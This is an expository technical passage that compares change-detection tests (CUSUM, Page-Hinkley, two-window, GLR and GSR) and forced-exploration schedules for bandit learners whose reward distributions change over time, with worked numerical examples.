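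The averaged false-alarm bound replaces r by a constant $C_1$ that contains the factor $(2\varepsilon)^M$. For ε = 0.1 and M = 100, the settings Liu and colleagues use in their two synthetic experiments, $C_1$ is about $2\times10^{-50}$, so the theory's recommended threshold, $\log(T/N)/C_1$, exceeds $10^{50}$. They instead tune the threshold h by simulation, starting from log(T/N), and advise others to do the same. Their tuned thresholds were 20 and 50 on the synthetic problems and 200 on the Yahoo data, while log(T/N) was between 9 and 12. The bounds that assume a good initial average are still a good guide to the test's behavior.

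### The Page-Hinkley test

The Page-Hinkley test does away with the initial sample. It compares each reward with the average of all rewards since the last restart, including the newest. Hartland, Gelly and colleagues (2006), in *Multi-Armed Bandit, Dynamic Environments and Meta-Bandits*, use it in Adapt-EvE, an early learner that reacts to alarms. They monitor only the arm that currently looks best, and only for a fall in its mean:

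$$m_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n}(y_k-\bar y_k+\varepsilon), \qquad \text{alarm when } \max_{k\le n} m_k - m_n > h,$$

where $\bar y_k$ is the average of the first k rewards. This looks unlike CUSUM but is nearly the same calculation. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* gives the identity behind it: a sum that resets at zero equals the ordinary running total minus its lowest value so far. Turned upside down, the identity makes the Page-Hinkley statistic equal to $g^-_k$ with $\bar y_k$ in place of $\hat u_0$, apart from a small difference at the start. Liu and colleagues use a version with both sums, which also detects rises.

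A running average has an obvious advantage during a long quiet stretch, since it keeps getting more accurate, while an unlucky initial average stays wrong until the next alarm. Its weakness appears after the change, when new rewards enter the average and pull it towards the new mean. Suppose the arm has given n rewards before the change and j since. The average has then moved a fraction j/(n + j) of the way, and the expected step of the sum is $\Delta n/(n+j)-\varepsilon$. Adding up the steps gives approximately

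$$\Delta\, n\log\!\Big(1+\frac{j}{n}\Big)-\varepsilon j .$$

This grows at first, peaks at $j = n(\Delta/\varepsilon-1)$ and then falls. In the example, the peak comes after $2n$ new samples, when the running average has reached 0.7 and the new rewards exceed it by only the allowance.

Whether the peak exceeds the threshold depends on n. With 1,000 old samples, the expected sum reaches 8.5 after 44 new ones, about as fast as with a fixed and correct average. It takes 51 new samples with 200 old ones, and 81 with the 77 plays that UCB had given arm 2 by round 4,000. With 65 or fewer old samples, the expected sum never reaches 8.5, so the test will probably miss the change. More data will not help, because by then the average has moved too far toward the new mean. A CUSUM with a fixed average accumulates evidence for as long as the new mean lasts.

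Liu and colleagues ran both tests with the same h. Page-Hinkley did better on a synthetic problem with about 10 changes in a million rounds, which they attribute to its steadier estimate. CUSUM did better on the Yahoo data, where changes were more frequent. They suggest that Page-Hinkley's running average drifts away before the test reacts. The arithmetic above supports this explanation, since frequent changes mean few old samples. They found no regret bound for the learner that uses Page-Hinkley.

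The test still needs an allowance and a threshold, and the usual choices differ widely. Hartland and colleagues found that an allowance of 0.005 and a threshold of 100 worked best on a benchmark of six problems with a million rounds each. Raising the threshold to 250 increased total regret from about 40,000 to 51,000, while varying the allowance a hundredfold changed regret by less than 5,000, roughly the margin of error. They also tried raising the threshold slightly after each false alarm and lowering it after each true one, which helped one version of their learner but not the other.

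CapyMOA, a current software library for learning from data streams, defaults to an allowance of 0.005, a threshold of 50 and a minimum of 30 samples before any alarm. Without its forgetting factor, a test with these defaults would detect the rise in the example after about 185 new samples if there were 1,000 old ones, and after about 700 if there were 77.

### Comparing two halves of a window

*Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) uses a test that adds up the older and newer halves of an arm's last w rewards separately and raises an alarm if the two totals differ by more than b. The test does not estimate a long-run mean. The paper's learner, M-UCB, applies the test to an arm once the arm has at least w rewards since the last restart.

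They set the threshold to

$$b=\sqrt{\tfrac{w}{2}\log(2AT^2)} .$$

When nothing has changed, the totals differ by more than b with probability at most $2e^{-2b^2/w} = 1/(AT^2)$, by McDiarmid's inequality, a general bound for functions of independent bounded variables. Each of the A arms has at most T windows, so the probability of any false alarm over the whole run is at most 1/T. This argument holds for any reward distribution between 0 and 1, while Liu and colleagues restrict their averaged bounds to rewards of 0 or 1.

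Each half holds w/2 rewards, so dividing b by w/2 turns the threshold into a difference between means:

$$\frac{2b}{w}=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2AT^2)}{w}} .$$

For A = 3 and T = 20,000, the logarithm is 21.6, and the difference between the halves' means needed for an alarm is $\sqrt{43.2/w}$. This is about 0.23 for w = 800 and 0.46 for w = 200. With a window of 42 rewards, the test could not raise an alarm even if the mean jumped from 0 to 1.

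These figures say when a change is large enough to trigger the alarm on average. For a detection with probability at least 1 − 1/T, Cao and colleagues add a margin for unlucky rewards and require a change of at least

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2AT^2)}{w}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2T)}{w}} .$$

| Window w | Threshold b | Halves must differ by | Change that the guarantee requires | Delay for the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 |
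|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 46 | 0.46 | 1.12 (impossible) | almost always missed |
| 800 | 93 | 0.23 | 0.56 | about 310 samples |
| 2,776 | 173 | 0.12 | 0.30 | about 580 samples |

The delays come from the same arithmetic. After j new samples, the totals of the two halves differ by about 0.3j, which for w = 800 reaches the threshold of 93 at j = 310. When the change is at the window's midpoint, the expected difference is 120, about two standard deviations above the threshold, so the test detects the rise about 98% of the time although the guarantee doesn't cover it. With w = 200, the expected difference peaks at 30 against a threshold of 46, and the probability of an alarm at that point is about 0.5%. Once the change has passed through the window, both halves contain only new rewards and the test can no longer detect it.

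The last row shows the window that Cao and colleagues' rule gives for a smallest change of 0.3. Filling it takes 2,776 plays of each arm, or more than 8,000 rounds for the three arms, but the segments in the example last 4,000 rounds. No choice of window therefore satisfies the conditions of the guarantee in this problem.

Cao and colleagues chose w = 800 for their synthetic problems by assuming changes of at least 0.6, and kept it for the Yahoo data. They acknowledge that their guarantee requires changes of at least 0.64 on the Yahoo data, where every actual change is below 0.1, and they take M-UCB's low regret there as evidence that it works well outside its assumptions. The test probably contributed nothing to that result. With their settings, it raises an alarm when the totals of the two halves of the window differ by more than 100, which means their averages must differ by about 0.27.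 A change of less than 0.1 gives an expected difference in totals of at most 40, which makes an alarm so unlikely that the low regret must come from the UCB learner and its forced exploration.

### What each test needs

The three tests differ little in computing time, since each does a fixed amount of work per reward, however long the arm's record is. The two-window test does this by keeping a total for each half of its window and adjusting the totals as one reward enters the window, one crosses from the newer half to the older, and one leaves. The two-window test, which Li and colleagues call lightweight, needs more memory than the others. It stores the last w rewards of every arm, 2,400 numbers in the example, while the other two store about four numbers per arm.

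| | Two-sided CUSUM | Page-Hinkley | Two windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | M, ε, h | ε, h | w, b |
| Stored per arm | initial average, two sums, a count | running average, two sums, a count | last w rewards |
| Old samples needed in the example | 200 | 66 or more | about 310 |
| Typical delay in the example | 43 samples | 51 samples after 200 old ones | 310 samples |

The last two rows use ε = 0.1, h = 8.5, M = 200 and w = 800. With these settings, the two-window test has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of a false alarm over the whole run, while the CUSUM raises a couple of false alarms per arm on average if the arm gets 20,000 samples. Raising h to about 26 gives the CUSUM the same guarantee as the two-window test, as long as its initial average is right. Its delay bound is then about 136 samples, still less than half the delay of the two-window test.

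The window test is slower because its threshold b must allow for the noise of all 800 rewards, even though the first 310 after the rise already provide enough evidence of it. Shrinking the window to 480 would cut the delay to about 240 samples, but the expected difference would barely reach the threshold, so the test would miss the rise about half the time.

Cao and colleagues present their test as simpler than CUSUM because the user need not specify the distributions before and after the change. Besson and colleagues object that it requires the same knowledge as the CUSUM of Liu and colleagues, the smallest change in an arm's mean. They are right, because although b follows from w, A and T, choosing the length w requires knowing the change size. Huang and colleagues make the same point about Adapt-EvE and add that the best tuning of all three learners may also depend on the number of changes.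 The CUSUM uses that number directly, in h = ln(T/N).

Choosing a small ε to be cautious also slows the detection of larger changes. Suppose the user of the CUSUM suspects that some changes are as small as 0.15 and halves ε to 0.05, the second setting that Besson and colleagues tried, with M = 400. At h = 8.5 the sums now drift down by only 0.05 per sample, and false alarms come about once in 800 samples instead of once in 9,000. Restoring the old rate takes a threshold of about 14. The delay bound for the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is then about 61 samples instead of 48, and the test needs twice as many initial samples.

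## Tests that need no assumed change size

The CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and two-window tests require the user to guess the smallest change worth detecting. Besson and colleagues avoid this with the Bernoulli generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test, which estimates the old mean, the new mean and the time of the change from the rewards. The user chooses only δ, the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

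### The Bernoulli GLR test

Suppose an arm's n rewards are coin flips. Either one coin produced all of them, or one coin produced the first s and another coin produced the rest. The bias that best fits a run of flips is the run's average. With the best-fitting biases in both explanations, the log-likelihood ratio in favor of a change after reward s is

$$Z_{s,n} = (n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n},\bar\mu) + s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s},\bar\mu),$$

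where $\bar\mu$ is the average of all n rewards and $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the average of rewards i to j. Z is large when $\bar\mu$ fits the two segments badly. The test computes Z for every split s, takes the largest value, and raises an alarm when that value reaches a threshold β(n, δ) that rises slowly with n.

For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, the overall average is 0.67. A split after the second reward gives segment averages of 0.5 and 0.75, with Z = 0.18. A split after the fifth gives averages of 0.8 and 0, with Z = 1.32. This is the largest Z among the five possible splits, but it is far below any threshold in use.

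Estimating the means reduces the statistic's drift only slightly if the arm has a long record before the change. The overall average then stays close to the old mean, so the older segment contributes almost nothing, and each new reward adds about kl(new mean, old mean). For arm 2's rise from 0.5 to 0.8, that is 0.193 per sample, the same drift as for the CUSUM that is given both distributions.

### Rewards that are not coin flips

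The test is valid for any rewards between 0 and 1. For x in that range, the convexity of the exponential function gives $e^{\lambda x} \le 1 - x + x e^{\lambda}$. Averaging both sides over a reward with mean μ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda X} \le 1-\mu+\mu e^{\lambda},$$

and the right-hand side is the exact value for a coin with bias μ. Besson and colleagues call such rewards sub-Bernoulli. The exponential bounds that limit how far a coin's average strays from its bias therefore hold for these rewards too. The price is speed. If an arm's rewards always lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the test still allows for the much larger noise of coin flips and needs more samples than a test that knew the true spread.

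Rewards between 0 and 1 are also sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, which means that the same exponential average is no larger than for a normal variable with standard deviation 1/2. Replacing kl(x, y) with $2(x-y)^2$ accordingly gives the Gaussian GLR test, whose statistic simplifies to

$$\max_s\ \frac{2s(n-s)}{n}\big(\hat\mu_{1:s}-\hat\mu_{s+1:n}\big)^2 .$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the Bernoulli statistic is never smaller than the Gaussian one, so at the same threshold the Bernoulli test raises its alarm no later. The difference is modest when the means are near 1/2 and large when they are near 0 or 1. If an article's click-through rate rises from 2% to 5%, with 1,000 showings on either side of the change, the Bernoulli statistic is about 6.9 and the Gaussian one 0.9, because the Gaussian test allows for a variance of 1/4, while clicks at these rates have a variance of about 0.03.

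Mukherjee and Maillard (2019) tested each split by putting a confidence interval around each segment's average and raising an alarm if the two intervals didn't overlap. With s older rewards, r = n − s newer ones, and the same β in both rules, the intervals separate when the averages differ by more than $\sqrt{\beta/2}\,(1/\sqrt{s}+1/\sqrt{r})$. The Gaussian GLR test needs a difference of only $\sqrt{\beta/2}\,\sqrt{1/s+1/r}$, which is smaller by a factor of √2 when the segments are equally long. Using the same β favors the GLR test, because its threshold must cover the errors of both segments together, while each interval covers only one. Besson and colleagues attribute the Bernoulli test's advantage to its use of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which suits rewards between 0 and 1 better than the plain difference does.

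### A proved threshold and a practical one

Besson and colleagues prove that a false alarm ever occurs with probability at most δ if the threshold is

$$\beta(n,\delta) = 2\,\mathcal{T}\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{3n^{3/2}}{\delta}\right) + 6\ln(1+\ln n), \qquad \mathcal{T}(x) \approx x + 4\ln\!\big(1+x+\sqrt{2x}\big)\ \text{ for } x\ge 5 .$$

The guarantee covers an endless sequence, so the user doesn't need to know T.

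Huang and Veeravalli's corresponding proof for the Gaussian test shows why such a threshold works. The overall average is the single value that best fits both segments, so replacing it with the true mean can only increase Z. A false alarm therefore requires at least one segment's average to be far from the true mean. For each possible split, a bound that holds for all segment lengths at once limits the probability of this. Huang and Veeravalli then divide δ among the splits, as for the CUSUM with a rising threshold, giving split s a share proportional to $s^{-3/2}$.

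The main term of the proved threshold is ln(3n^1.5/δ), but the correction terms add up to more than this at realistic sample sizes. With T = 20,000 and δ = 1/√T, as in the experiments of Besson and colleagues, the main term at n = 200 is 14.0 and the full threshold is 44.7. The proved threshold appeared conservative in their simulations, so they recommend ln(n^1.5/δ), which is 12.9 for the same values. This is nearly the rising CUSUM threshold with r = 1.5, so it does not account for estimating two means, and they do not prove that it keeps the false-alarm probability below δ.

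For the Gaussian statistic, Besson and colleagues cite a much smaller threshold from Maillard (2019), (1 + 1/n) ln(3n^1.5/δ), along with a false-alarm proof. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) describes the arguments in Maillard's paper as "doubtful". Huang and Veeravalli prove the Gaussian guarantee with a larger threshold,

$$\beta(n,\delta) = 6\log(1+\log n) + \tfrac52\log\frac{4n^{3/2}}{\delta} + 11 .$$

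This threshold is exactly twice the one their proof needs for a single segment, and the doubling cancels the GLR test's advantage over confidence intervals. Intervals built from the single-segment threshold have the same guarantee and do not overlap whenever the GLR statistic reaches the doubled threshold.

| Threshold | Statistic | Value at n = 200 | New samples needed after 1,000 old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
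| ln(n^1.5/δ), unproved | Bernoulli | 12.9 | 87 |
| Maillard's, proof disputed | Gaussian | 14.1 | 102 |
| Besson and colleagues', proved | Bernoulli | 44.7 | about 345 |
| Huang and Veeravalli's, proved | Gaussian | 57.8 | about 600 |

The last column is for the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 with δ = 1/√T, and it assumes that each segment's sample average equals its true mean. In real data, noise and the choice of the best split usually make the statistic somewhat larger.

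### How the old record limits the test

Suppose arm 2 has given 100 rewards at mean 0.5 and then 100 at mean 0.8. The overall average is 0.65, and the split at the change gives

$$100\,\mathrm{kl}(0.5,0.65)+100\,\mathrm{kl}(0.8,0.65) = 4.7+5.4 = 10.1 .$$

The practical threshold is 12.9, so the test raises no alarm. After 200 new rewards, the overall average is 0.7 and the statistic is 8.7 + 5.1 ≈ 13.9. The threshold has risen to 13.5, so the test raises an alarm.

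A CUSUM statistic would roughly double when the number of new rewards doubled, but here the second hundred new rewards added only 3.7. As new rewards accumulate, the overall average moves towards the new mean, and the statistic approaches a ceiling of $s\,\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.8)$ for s old rewards, or 0.223 per old reward, so more new data cannot make up for having too few old rewards.

| Old samples | New samples needed, Bernoulli GLR | New samples needed, Gaussian GLR |
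|---|---|---|
| 75 | never | never |
| 77 | about 540 | never |
| 100 | 184 | about 370 |
| 200 | 104 | 122 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 94 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 98 |

Both columns use the threshold ln(n^1.5/δ). In the running example, UCB had played arm 2 about 77 times by round 4,000, which is right at the limit of what the Bernoulli test can use. Beyond a few hundred old samples, the delay starts to rise again because the threshold's growth outweighs the gain from a better estimate of the old mean.

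The two-window test with w = 800 took about 310 samples to detect the same rise. The GLR test is faster because its newer segment can be as short as the evidence allows, and it compares that segment with the whole older record.

### The GSR test

The GLR test keeps only the most convincing split, as CUSUM does. The generalized Shiryaev-Roberts (GSR) test adds up the likelihood ratios of all splits, like the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, but with estimated means:

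$$W_n = \sum_{s=1}^{n} e^{Z_{s,n}}, \qquad \text{alarm when } \log W_n \ge \beta(n,\delta)+\log n .$$

As with known distributions, the extra log n makes up for summing n terms, so the GSR test has the same false-alarm guarantee as the GLR test.

The extra log n also means that this GSR test can never raise an alarm before the GLR test on the same rewards, because $W_n$ can reach $n e^{\beta}$ only if its largest term is at least $e^{\beta}$. In the example with 100 rewards on each side of the change, about ten splits nearest the change supply most of the sum. They lift $\log W_n$ to about 12.5, which is 2.4 above the GLR statistic, but the threshold is higher by log 200 = 5.3. With 1,000 rewards before the change, the GSR test needs about 115 after it to raise an alarm, compared with 87 for the GLR test. The GSR test could be faster only with a lower threshold, which would need its own proof.

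Experiments by Huang and colleagues agree with this. They ran all four tests with klUCB on problems with 5 arms and 100,000 rounds. With 9.6 changes per run on average, the Bernoulli GLR test raised 8.5 alarms per run, the Bernoulli GSR test 8.0, the Gaussian GLR test 7.7 and the Gaussian GSR test 7.2. With about 3,160 changes per run, far too many to detect individually, the counts in the same order were 176, 106, 128 and 76. The GSR tests' lower counts may come partly from the formula for $W_n$, which the paper prints with an extra factor of 1/n. If the simulations used that factor, they counted log n twice.

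### How long detection takes in the worst case

Huang and Veeravalli bound the latency of the Gaussian GLR and GSR tests, the delay that a test exceeds with probability at most $\delta_D$. Their theorem requires a pre-change window, meaning that the change comes only after the arm has given m samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, m must exceed 2β(T, δ)/Δ². If δ is no larger than $\delta_D$, the latency d then satisfies

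$$\frac1m+\frac1d = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\,\beta(T,\delta)},$$

up to rounding, where β is the threshold of the test in question. With a window of twice the minimum length, d equals m, and both are of order

$$\frac{\log T+\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

This matches the log T in the lower bound that holds for every test. Huang and Veeravalli note that the results also hold if the noise distribution varies from sample to sample, as long as the noise stays independent and sub-Gaussian.

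Detection takes longer when there are few samples from before the change, because the test compares the average of the m old samples with the average of the d new ones. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/m + 1/d, and more new samples reduce only the 1/d term. The proof requires the noise in this difference to be small compared with the change size Δ, so 1/m + 1/d must stay below a fixed limit, and a smaller m requires a larger d.

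For the GLR test in the example, with T = 20,000 and δ = 1/√T, β(T, δ) is 78.3 and the minimum window is about 1,740 samples of one arm. The latency is about 13,400 samples with a window of 2,000, 3,480 with a window of 3,480, and 2,110 with a window of 10,000. The window and latency together take at least 6,960 samples, but a segment in the example has only 4,000 rounds for all three arms. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this problem, although the test with the practical threshold detects the rise after about a hundred new samples.

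Much of this distance comes from the proof. Huang and Veeravalli also treat a GLR test that knows the old mean, and bound its latency by

$$\frac{1}{2\Delta^2}\left(\sqrt{\beta'(T,\delta)}+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta_D)}\right)^2,$$

where β′ is about half of β. With $\delta_D$ = δ, this gives about 410 samples in the example. An endless old record would reveal the old mean exactly, so the two bounds should then agree, but the bound for an unknown mean never falls below 1,740. About half of the fourfold difference comes from the doubled threshold. The rest arises because the proof sets aside half of Δ for noise, whatever $\delta_D$ is. Handling the noise as in the known-mean proof would lower 1,740 to about 700.

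### Simulated latencies

Huang and Veeravalli ran the GLR tests on the simulated problem they had used for the CUSUM, in which the mean of normal rewards with standard deviation 1 jumps from 0 to 1. For T from 5,000 to 100,000, the latencies again grew in proportion to log T. The latency bound for the test that estimates both means was far above the simulated values, and Huang and Veeravalli suggest it could be tightened. For T = 20,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 640 samples, while the statistic reaches its threshold after about 156 on average.

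They also found that not knowing the old mean seemed to increase latency more than not knowing the new one. The GLR test that is given the old mean had a latency closer to that of the CUSUM with known distributions than to that of the GLR test that estimates both means. This ordering follows from the thresholds, which at T = 20,000 are 24.9 for the CUSUM with r = 2, 38.4 for the GLR test given the old mean and 77.5 for the GLR test that estimates both. These thresholds correspond to average delays of about 50, 77 and 156 samples.

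Not knowing the old mean added almost nothing to the latency, because the change always came after at least T − 1,000 samples, and T − 1,000 was never below 4,000. The simulations therefore don't show how latency grows when few samples precede the change, as is usual for an arm that a bandit learner rarely pulls.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* gives another method for sub-Gaussian rewards, also with a high-probability bound on the delay. The bound depends on the smallest divergence between any two sub-Gaussian distributions with the given means, rather than the divergence between the actual distributions. For the rise from 0.5 to 0.8, these divergences are close, at 0.18 and 0.193. For a click-through rate that rises from 2% to 5%, they are 0.0018 and 0.016, so the bound is about nine times longer than it would be if it used the actual divergence.

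### Computing time and down-sampling

CUSUM needs only one line of arithmetic per reward because a new reward doesn't change which earlier starting point is best. In the GLR statistic, a new reward changes each split's newer average by a different amount, so the best split can change. A direct implementation therefore recomputes Z for every split after every reward. For one arm with 20,000 rewards, that takes about 200 million evaluations, compared with 20,000 updates for CUSUM. Besson and colleagues give the total computation for a learner with GLR tests as order AT², compared with AT for UCB.

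They reduce the computation by down-sampling, which means running the test only at some times and trying only some splits. This cannot raise the false-alarm probability, because it only removes chances for an alarm. In their experiments, they test every 10 time steps and try every fifth split, which cuts the computation by a factor of about 50, and they report a negligible effect on regret.

In the example, testing every 10 steps delays an alarm by at most 9 steps. If the test checks only every fifth split, some candidate lies within two rewards of the true change. Each misplaced reward lowers the statistic by about 0.2, and two or three more samples make up for the loss.

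Huang and Veeravalli instead try only the 700 most recent splits. This does no harm in their simulations, where the change is large, but it again limits how small a change the test can detect. The newer segment has at most 700 samples, so for rewards between 0 and 1 and a change of size Δ, the Gaussian statistic stays near or below 1,400Δ², apart from noise. At sample 20,000 the practical threshold is 19.8, so the test would usually miss changes smaller than about 0.12.

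Huang and Veeravalli state that they cannot down-sample the splits of the GSR test, and Huang and colleagues instead run it every 10 steps. GSR sums over the splits, so keeping one split in five divides the sum by about five and lowers $\log W_n$ by 1.6, while the threshold stays the same. False alarms remain under control, but detection slows down. A corrected threshold would probably solve this. If the test sums over K splits, the proof works with log K in place of log n, so the threshold falls by the same 1.6.

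### Exact tests at constant cost

Ward, Romano and colleagues (2023) describe two older shortcuts in *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*. One tests a few fixed distances into the past, and the other runs a grid of CUSUMs for several possible new means. Both lose power if the actual change falls between the chosen values. The paper's algorithm computes the exact GLR statistic and builds on FOCuS, a method for normal rewards.

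The algorithm saves time by discarding splits that can never again give the largest value. To look for a rise, it divides the rewards into blocks whose averages increase from oldest to newest. If the newest block's average is no higher than the previous block's, the algorithm merges the two and drops the split between them. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 form the blocks (1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0), with averages 0.5 and 0.75, so only the split after the second reward remains a candidate for a rise. A second list, with decreasing averages, handles falls and keeps the splits after the first and fifth rewards. Each split enters a list once and leaves it at most once, so pruning takes constant work per reward on average.

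About log n splits survive in each list, or 10 after 20,000 rewards. The algorithm usually doesn't have to evaluate them all. It stores an upper bound on the statistic of the older splits, and if this bound plus the value for the newest split is below the threshold, no alarm is possible. On 50 simulated sequences of a million coin flips, the algorithm settled at about 15 arithmetic operations per reward. Before a change, it evaluated one split per reward on average, compared with 7.4 without the bound. The number of evaluations rises briefly between a change and its detection. Ward and colleagues show by experiment that the computation per reward stays constant, but they don't prove it.

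*A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (2023) gives a version for binary data that stores little more than the numbers of ones and zeros since each surviving split. Ward and colleagues show that the pruning is the same for normal, Poisson and binomial rewards, and that it also works when the means before and after the change are both unknown. Since the Bernoulli GLR statistic depends only on average rewards, the method should work unchanged for any rewards between 0 and 1, and it should also work with a rising threshold. A bandit learner could then run the full test on every arm without down-sampling, though Huang and colleagues still thinned the splits in 2025. The pruning doesn't help the GSR test, which sums over all splits, including those that can never give the largest term.

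## Sampling the arms the learner neglects

By the time arm 2 rises to 0.8 in the running example, UCB has almost stopped playing it, so the test on arm 2 gets hardly any data. Most learners that restart after alarms therefore include forced exploration, which means playing arms regardless of their past rewards. Each of these plays adds regret if the arm is poor.

### Low regret on a stationary problem has a price

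In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, the preprint of their 2011 paper, Garivier and Moulines (2008) show that a learner whose regret grows like log T on stationary problems must have regret of at least order T/log T on some problems where the distributions change. Besson and colleagues show more generally that a learner with regret R(T) on some stationary problem has regret of at least cT/R(T), for a constant c, on another problem with at most two change-points.

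In a simple version of the argument, some arm's mean reward on the stationary problem is g below the best arm's. Each play of this arm adds g to the expected regret R(T), so the learner plays it at most R(T)/g times on average. If the T rounds are divided into windows of length L, the expected number of plays in at least one window is at most L·R(T)/(gT). Setting L = gT/(2R(T)) makes this bound one half, so with probability at least one half the learner never plays the arm in that window.

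Now let the arm jump to g′ above the best arm when the window opens and drop back when it closes. Until the learner plays the arm, its rewards look exactly as they did on the stationary problem, so it still ignores the arm for the whole window with probability at least one half. Its regret is at least

$$\frac{g'L}{2} = \frac{g\,g'}{4}\cdot\frac{T}{R(T)}.$$

The guaranteed loss is small on short horizons but grows quickly with the horizon. With the means of the first segment held fixed, UCB plays arm 3 about 55 times in 20,000 rounds, so the window is 182 rounds long. If arm 3's mean jumps to 1, the loss is about 27. Over 20 million rounds, UCB plays arm 3 only about 93 times, so the window grows to 107,000 rounds and the loss to about 16,000, almost 600 times as large.

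The two regrets balance when R(T) is of order √T. Garivier and Moulines show that this is the best possible worst-case rate when distributions can change. Besson and colleagues conclude that a learner should play every arm, including those that look poor, about once every √(AT/N) rounds. In the example, this means once every 122 rounds, which is more often than UCB was playing either poor arm by round 4,000.

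Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering how many samples the test needs. A good test needs on the order of log T samples of an arm, and UCB takes a number of rounds proportional to T to collect that many from a poor arm. Without forced plays, the detection delay and therefore the regret can grow linearly in T. Mukherjee and Maillard avoid forced plays by assuming that all arms change together.

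### Schedules for forced plays

In each round, CUSUM-UCB, the learner of Liu and colleagues, makes a forced play with probability α, choosing an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise plays the arm with the highest index. Besson and colleagues set α to √(NA log T/T), which is 0.077 in the example. Each arm then gets a forced play once every 39 rounds on average, but about 7% of the waits exceed 100 rounds.

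M-UCB, the learner of Cao and colleagues, uses a fixed rotation. It divides time into blocks of A/α rounds, plays each arm once at the start of a block, and uses UCB for the remaining rounds. In the example a block has 39 rounds, three of them forced. Besson and colleagues prove that with this kind of rotation, any n rounds without a restart contain at least αn/A plays of each arm, rounded down. A regret proof can therefore convert a delay measured in samples to one measured in rounds by multiplying by A/α. In the example, the rotation collects 48 samples of an arm within about 1,900 rounds. Random plays take that long on average, but in one run out of twenty they take about 2,300 rounds or more.

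Both rates depend on N, which the learner may not know. GLR-klUCB, the learner of Besson and colleagues, replaces N with a count of its own alarms. After k − 1 alarms it rotates at the rate

$$\alpha_k = \alpha_0\sqrt{\frac{kA\log T}{T}} .$$

With α₀ = 1, each arm in the example gets a forced play every 78 rounds before the first alarm, every 55 rounds after it, and every 35 rounds after the fourth alarm. A false alarm raises the rate of forced plays for the rest of the run, while a missed change does not raise it, even though more probing would have helped.

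AdSwitch (Auer and colleagues, 2019) also ties its rate of forced plays to the number of alarms, but it makes these plays in batches. It draws a change size Δ from a grid, with larger sizes more likely, and then plays a discarded arm on the order of 1/Δ² times in a row, enough to reveal a change of that size. It looks for small changes less often because detecting them takes long batches and missing them adds little regret per round.

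The schedules so far hold the rate constant between alarms. Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, let it fall instead. The learner still plays all the arms once per session, but the sessions move further and further apart. If one session starts u rounds after the last alarm, the next starts

$$\Big(\sqrt{u}+\frac{A}{2\lambda}\Big)^2$$

rounds after that alarm, where λ is a tuning constant. The square root of the elapsed time thus grows by the same amount with every session. After n rounds without an alarm the learner has made about 2λ√n forced plays, and the current rate is λ/√n. The total over all segments is at most 2λ√((N+1)T) if the learner restarts at each change, however long the segments are, and the schedule never uses N.

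This schedule is slow to detect changes that come late in a segment. With λ = 2.43, a 4,000-round segment contains about 310 forced plays, the same as with α = 0.077. Each arm then gets a forced play every 12 rounds at round 100, shortly after an alarm, but only every 39 rounds at round 1,000 and every 78 at round 4,000. If arm 2's mean rises at round 4,000, collecting 48 forced samples of it takes about 4,600 rounds, compared with 1,900 under a constant rate.

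In simulations over 20,000 rounds with five segments, the falling rate reduced the regret of both CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB. However, the simulated problem favored schedules with fewer forced plays. The arms rotated through means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so every arm changed at every change-point, and a test could detect the change from the arm the learner was already playing, without forced plays. The 2026 framework of Li and colleagues extends the schedule to restless bandits.

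### From samples to rounds

The table converts the delays in detecting arm 2's rise from 0.5 to 0.8 into rounds, assuming the arm is played only when forced, once every 39 rounds.

| Test | New samples needed | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM (ε = 0.1), after 200 old samples | 48 | about 1,900 |
| Bernoulli GLR, after 200 old samples | 104 | about 4,100 |
| Bernoulli GLR, after 100 old samples | 184 | about 7,200 |
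| Two windows (w = 800) | 310 | about 12,100 |

Segments last 4,000 rounds, so only the CUSUM detects the rise in time, and it takes nearly half the segment to do so. That delay assumes that the CUSUM has already averaged its first 200 rewards, but collecting them takes 7,800 rounds at one sample every 39 rounds. Arm 2 gets only about 103 forced plays during the first segment.

The learner usually shortens these delays. In GLR-klUCB, the rewards from forced plays also enter the learner's own record, so they raise arm 2's average after the change. With UCB as the learner, about 18 forced plays, or 700 rounds, typically lift arm 2's index above arm 1's. UCB then plays arm 2 more and more often, and these plays supply most of the 184 new samples the GLR test needs. The test has them after perhaps 1,000 rounds instead of 7,200.

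Sharing the record also reduces the regret from forced plays, because they replace plays that UCB would have made anyway. By round 4,000, UCB alone would have played arm 2 about 77 times and arm 3 about 37 times. Raising both counts to 103 adds about 25 to the regret of the first segment. Huang and colleagues keep the rewards of forced plays out of the learner's record so that a regret bound for the stationary learner carries over unchanged. UCB then makes all its own exploratory plays as well, and the forced plays add about 50 to the regret of each segment.

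### Probing many actions through a few

Rotating through all the arms is slow when there are many. With 100 arms and α = 0.077, each arm gets a forced play only once every 1,300 rounds. If the arms are related, playing a few of them can reveal changes in the others. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts forced plays to a covering set, chosen before the run so that any change to be detected alters the mean of at least one observation from the set.

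In a linear bandit, for instance, each action is a vector whose mean reward is its inner product with an unknown parameter vector. In ten dimensions, if the means of ten linearly independent actions haven't changed, then neither the parameter vector nor the mean of any other action has changed. Probing those ten therefore covers all 100 actions, and each of the ten gets a forced play every 130 rounds.

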